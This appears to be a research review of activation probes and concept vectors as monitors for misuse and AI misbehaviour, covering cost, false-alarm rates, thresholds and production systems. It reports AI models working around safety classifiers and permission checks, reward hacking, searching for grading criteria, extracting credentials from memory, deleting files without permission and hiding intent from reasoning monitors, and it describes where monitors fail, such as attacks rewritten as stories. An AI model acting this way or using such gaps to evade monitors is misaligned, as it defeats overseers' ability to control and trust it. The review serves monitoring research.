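Concept vectors take so little compute that an operator could run a thousand of them on every token. But for rare behaviours they raise too many false alarms for an operator to act on their results alone, so they work best as a filter that picks texts for a slower monitor to check. Most of the evidence comes from trained probes rather than differences in means. Many of these probes combine tokens or layers in ways that a single vector can't, so a plain concept vector would probably do worse.

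### Cost

In a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, reading all 1,036 of Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors at one layer would add about 0.05% to the model's computation. The model does about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly one per parameter, and reading the vectors takes 1,036 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million. Reading them at all 32 layers would add about 1.7%.

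Reading every text with a second model of the same size would roughly double the computation. Smaller models use less, but the text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computation used by the model they protected.

The arithmetic doesn't include the work of getting activations to the monitor in time. According to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), serving software processes many users' requests in one batch and changes which requests are in the batch at every step, so the monitor has to match each activation to its request. The operator can make the model wait for each reading or let the monitor run alongside it. In vLLM, a widely used serving engine, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch, and a flagged request usually produces at least one more token before it stops.

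Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this overhead for a probe that reads Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 weights, a twelfth of the number of values in the 1,036 vectors combined. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the model's four processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

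### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 text in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million texts, 100 show the behaviour and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 texts, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

That rate is realistic for serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. Anthropic's monitoring found them in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

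Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more cases. The next table starts from the figures above and assumes that readings are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| False positive rate | Cases caught out of 100 | False alarms per million texts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
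| 0.01% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

This hypothetical monitor has an AUROC of 0.995, higher than almost any probe achieves on realistic data. Even so, at the strictest threshold it misses more than half the cases, and most of its flags are false positives.

Running many monitors multiplies the false positives. If 1,036 vectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, they produce an average of 10.4 false flags per text. Many of the vectors overlap, so some texts get dozens of false flags and others get none, but the average stays the same. Each vector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the whole set to produce only one false flag per hundred texts.

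### Choosing a threshold

Such low false positive rates are hard to verify because doing so takes many harmless texts. A simple method is to set the threshold at the highest reading from a sample of harmless texts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the sample size this requires. If more than 5% of all harmless texts exceeded the threshold, the chance that none of the m texts in the sample did would be less than 0.95ᵐ. For m = 59 this is just under 5%, so 59 texts are enough to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. At the same confidence, a rate of 1% takes 299 texts, 0.01% takes about 30,000, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

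The texts must be independent and resemble the ones the monitor will see. Ten messages from one conversation don't count as ten texts. The operator also has to decide what counts as one alarm. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

if the errors are independent. A monitor that checks every token has thousands of chances to be wrong. The safest approach is to take the highest reading from each complete harmless task and set the threshold on those.

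### Adding a second monitor

A false alarm matters less if it only triggers another check. Suppose the first monitor passes its 10,089 flagged texts to a language model that also catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. If the two monitors make independent errors, the language model flags 81 real cases and about 100 harmless texts. About 45% of the remaining flags are correct, and the language model processes only about 1% of all the texts. However, the combined system misses 19 real cases, up from 10 with the first monitor alone.

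Lowering the first threshold would recover some of these. In the same example, a 5% false positive rate would let the first monitor catch about 98 of the 100 cases, but the language model would have to read five times as many texts.

The benefit depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the language model repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides some evidence that reading activations helps here. The errors of a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science requests, so the system used it to decide which exchanges to check again.

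### High-stakes requests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a word count could easily classify. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

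The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users.

Some of the errors came from single words. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without "emergency". It could also miss requests that used ethical language, such as one for "responsible money laundering".

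McKenzie and colleagues also tested a two-stage system that sent the texts closest to the median probe score to a language model. With one fine-tuned 8B model, the system was as accurate when it sent 40% of the texts as when the model checked them all. Sending texts near the median suits their test data, in which half the texts were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median text would almost certainly be harmless, so an operator would need to send the texts with the highest scores instead.

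Gao tested thresholds on three tasks: detecting high-stakes requests, predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. The table gives the share of cases caught with thresholds designed for at most 5% false alarms. The text monitor used only features of the wording for high-stakes requests, but for the other two tasks it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

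| Task | AUROC, activations only | Caught from text | Caught from activations | Caught from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Requests the model will refuse | 0.934 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Hidden instructions the agent will obey | 0.803 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Activations clearly helped in the first two tasks. In the third, a version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. For the main monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20% on the test data, probably because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds. The detection rates are uncertain with only 38 cases, but the results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a monitor will work well at a chosen threshold.

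### Cyberattack requests in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was that the probes were trained on short prompts, but real prompts can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

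Averaging a monitor's readings over a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a reading of 10, and every other token in the prompt has a reading of 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 5, but in a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is 0.005. Taking the highest reading avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each of 100,000 tokens had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, about 10% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger one.

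Both problems appear in the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two monitors in the table use a single direction and are the closest to a concept vector.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| One direction, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
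| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The probe works much better than either single-direction monitor and uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model.

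The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2% of attacks disguised with known tricks, compared with 9% for Flash. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Using the probe for the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error overlap.

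The researchers studied only the prompts that users sent. Detecting a model's own misbehaviour also requires readings while it writes.

### Misuse of agents

The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam scores every token as an agent works and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions, many of them from an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out cyberattacks. They compared it with Kimi K3 and two other language models, which read each passage with the text before it. The table gives the results for Kimi K3, with thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

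| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages in agent sessions caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe did far better on sessions like those in its training data. On isolated requests, it caught slightly more but raised twice as many false alarms. The language models did better there when compared at the same low false positive rate. The figures for ordinary coding sessions are harder to compare, because the probe checked every token while Kimi K3 scored whole sessions.

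The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 in agent sessions doesn't prove that activations contain information missing from the text. Language models labelled both the training and test passages by answering a series of questions about the same policy. The probe was trained on a million of these labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a prompt and made one judgement per passage. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

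The probe was still improving when the researchers ran out of data, but Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors had nearly stopped changing after 128 stories per side. So collecting more examples of the same kind would help a flexible probe more than a difference-in-means vector.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam that the security company Gray Swan had recorded. The share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to look for ways to evade it. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

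### Readings during coding and reasoning

Scherbakov and colleagues applied their vectors to longer tasks in exploratory case studies. These studies come closer than the work on trained probes to using ordinary concept vectors as monitors, but they don't include alarm thresholds or measure detection rates.

In the first study, three models worked on two impossible coding tasks. One had a speed requirement that couldn't be met, and the other had a test that contradicted the task's instructions. Each model attempted each task 32 times and could edit files, run tests, submit its work or give up.

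Besides the rise in fear, the researchers found that other readings followed the cycle of editing and testing. In Qwen3-8B, readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the agent ran tests and fell when it wrote files. In Llama-3.1-8B, readings for confirmation bias and acceptance of shortcuts did the same. This pattern may reflect how the agent responds to failure, but it could also arise because running a test and writing a file produce different kinds of text. The researchers did not check whether the readings predicted which attempts would end in cheating.

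These readings could not be used as live alarms in their current form, because the researchers could standardise them only after each episode had ended. A live monitor would need a reference set from earlier episodes to standardise against.

The second study covered 198 difficult science questions and 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had lower uncertainty readings when it reasoned towards correct answers than when it reasoned towards wrong ones, and during correct reasoning its readings shifted sharply towards confidence near the end. Correct reasoning also had higher readings for keeping track of intermediate results, while incorrect reasoning had higher readings for planning, slow thinking and admitting ignorance.

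It is unclear whether this pattern would help an operator spot wrong answers. Harder problems probably produce both more errors and more expressions of doubt, and a text monitor could also detect the doubt. The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into 50 equal parts, so an operator can't tell which parts are "near the end" until the model has finished. They also picked out the eight largest differences among 1,036 concepts. Even if none of the concepts were related to correctness, about 52 would differ at the 5% significance level. Testing the pattern on new questions and scoring how well it predicts errors would show whether it is useful.

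The vectors also responded to jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. The added characters shifted readings taken just before the reply towards generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. This is encouraging because the characters look meaningless to a human reader. The researchers reported which concepts shifted most, but not how many attacks a threshold would catch or how many harmless requests it would flag.

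### Uses in system cards

Developers publish system cards to explain how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company used internal readings to monitor training, investigate destructive actions and assess the model's welfare.

The training monitor is the closest to an alarm system. It used components of a sparse autoencoder instead of differences in means, but Anthropic chose them by contrasting examples of named concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress. The company then followed several steps:

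1. It sampled transcripts from training and recorded each component's highest activation.
2. It flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria while a component for strategic manipulation was active. In another, a fault in the training setup had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and a component for guilt was active while it emptied them instead. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way. These cases show that internal readings can help reviewers find real problems, but Anthropic did not report how many flags were useful or how many problems the monitor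 missed.

Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, by computing emotion vectors for the new model with the method from the earlier Claude study. Readings for pleasant emotions rose before such actions. Steering towards those emotions made the actions more likely, and steering towards unpleasant emotions made them less likely. In the earlier study, however, steering towards desperation had increased blackmail and cheating. A monitor that watched only for desperation could therefore miss a model that deletes files while its readings for pleasant emotions are high.

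For the welfare assessment, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Readings from emotion vectors were then compared with another language model's ratings of the emotions expressed in the replies, and the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. In one reply, the model described something like resistance and said it was not distress. The reply was rated low for expressed distress, but its depression readings were two standard deviations above average. The vector may have detected an emotion that the model denied, or only the discussion of emotion. Anthropic doesn't treat the readings as evidence about whether the model has experiences.

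### Monitors that read only text

A language model can monitor any other model whose text it can see, explain its own decisions, and follow a new policy as soon as someone changes its prompt. A concept vector requires access to the monitored model's activations and new examples for each concept, but it uses much less compute and can raise an alarm before the model finishes a sentence.

Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has processed, so an ideal reader of all that text could in principle predict the model's behaviour at least as well as a monitor that reads activations. Activations have a practical advantage because the model has already done much of the interpretation.

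That advantage could matter most when a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal what the model is doing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with faulty rewards cheated in at least 59% of coding attempts and at least 93% of attempts at two other kinds of task. Monitors that read the models' reasoning scored at most 0.34 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Replacing the monitor with a much newer model raised the score by only about 0.1 on average. The experiment did not test activation monitors, so it doesn't show that concept vectors would do better.

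Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Reading activations relies less on what a model writes, but it still depends on the model not altering its activations in response to the monitor.

### Models that describe activations in words

Another kind of monitor, which Anthropic calls an activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a sentence. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe what the activation at one token represents. Nobody has to choose a concept in advance, so a verbalizer can reveal concepts missing from an operator's list of vectors.

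In one case, Claude lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. The verbalizer described this as an attempt to extract secrets from an active process. In another case, a safety classifier blocked a risky setting in a script, and Claude planned a way around the block. Autoencoder components for policy violation and concealment were active, which alone might have suggested that Claude knew it was doing something wrong. But the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate.

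A verbalizer's descriptions can also be false. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer may invent details, and gives more weight to a concept that appears in the descriptions of several tokens. A concept vector's readings can be wrong too, but they are always the same for the same activation, so an operator can measure the errors and set a threshold. Free-form descriptions need another model or a person to interpret them, and writing a sentence for every token would take far more compute than taking a thousand readings. A verbalizer is therefore better suited to investigating tokens that a monitor that uses less compute has already flagged.
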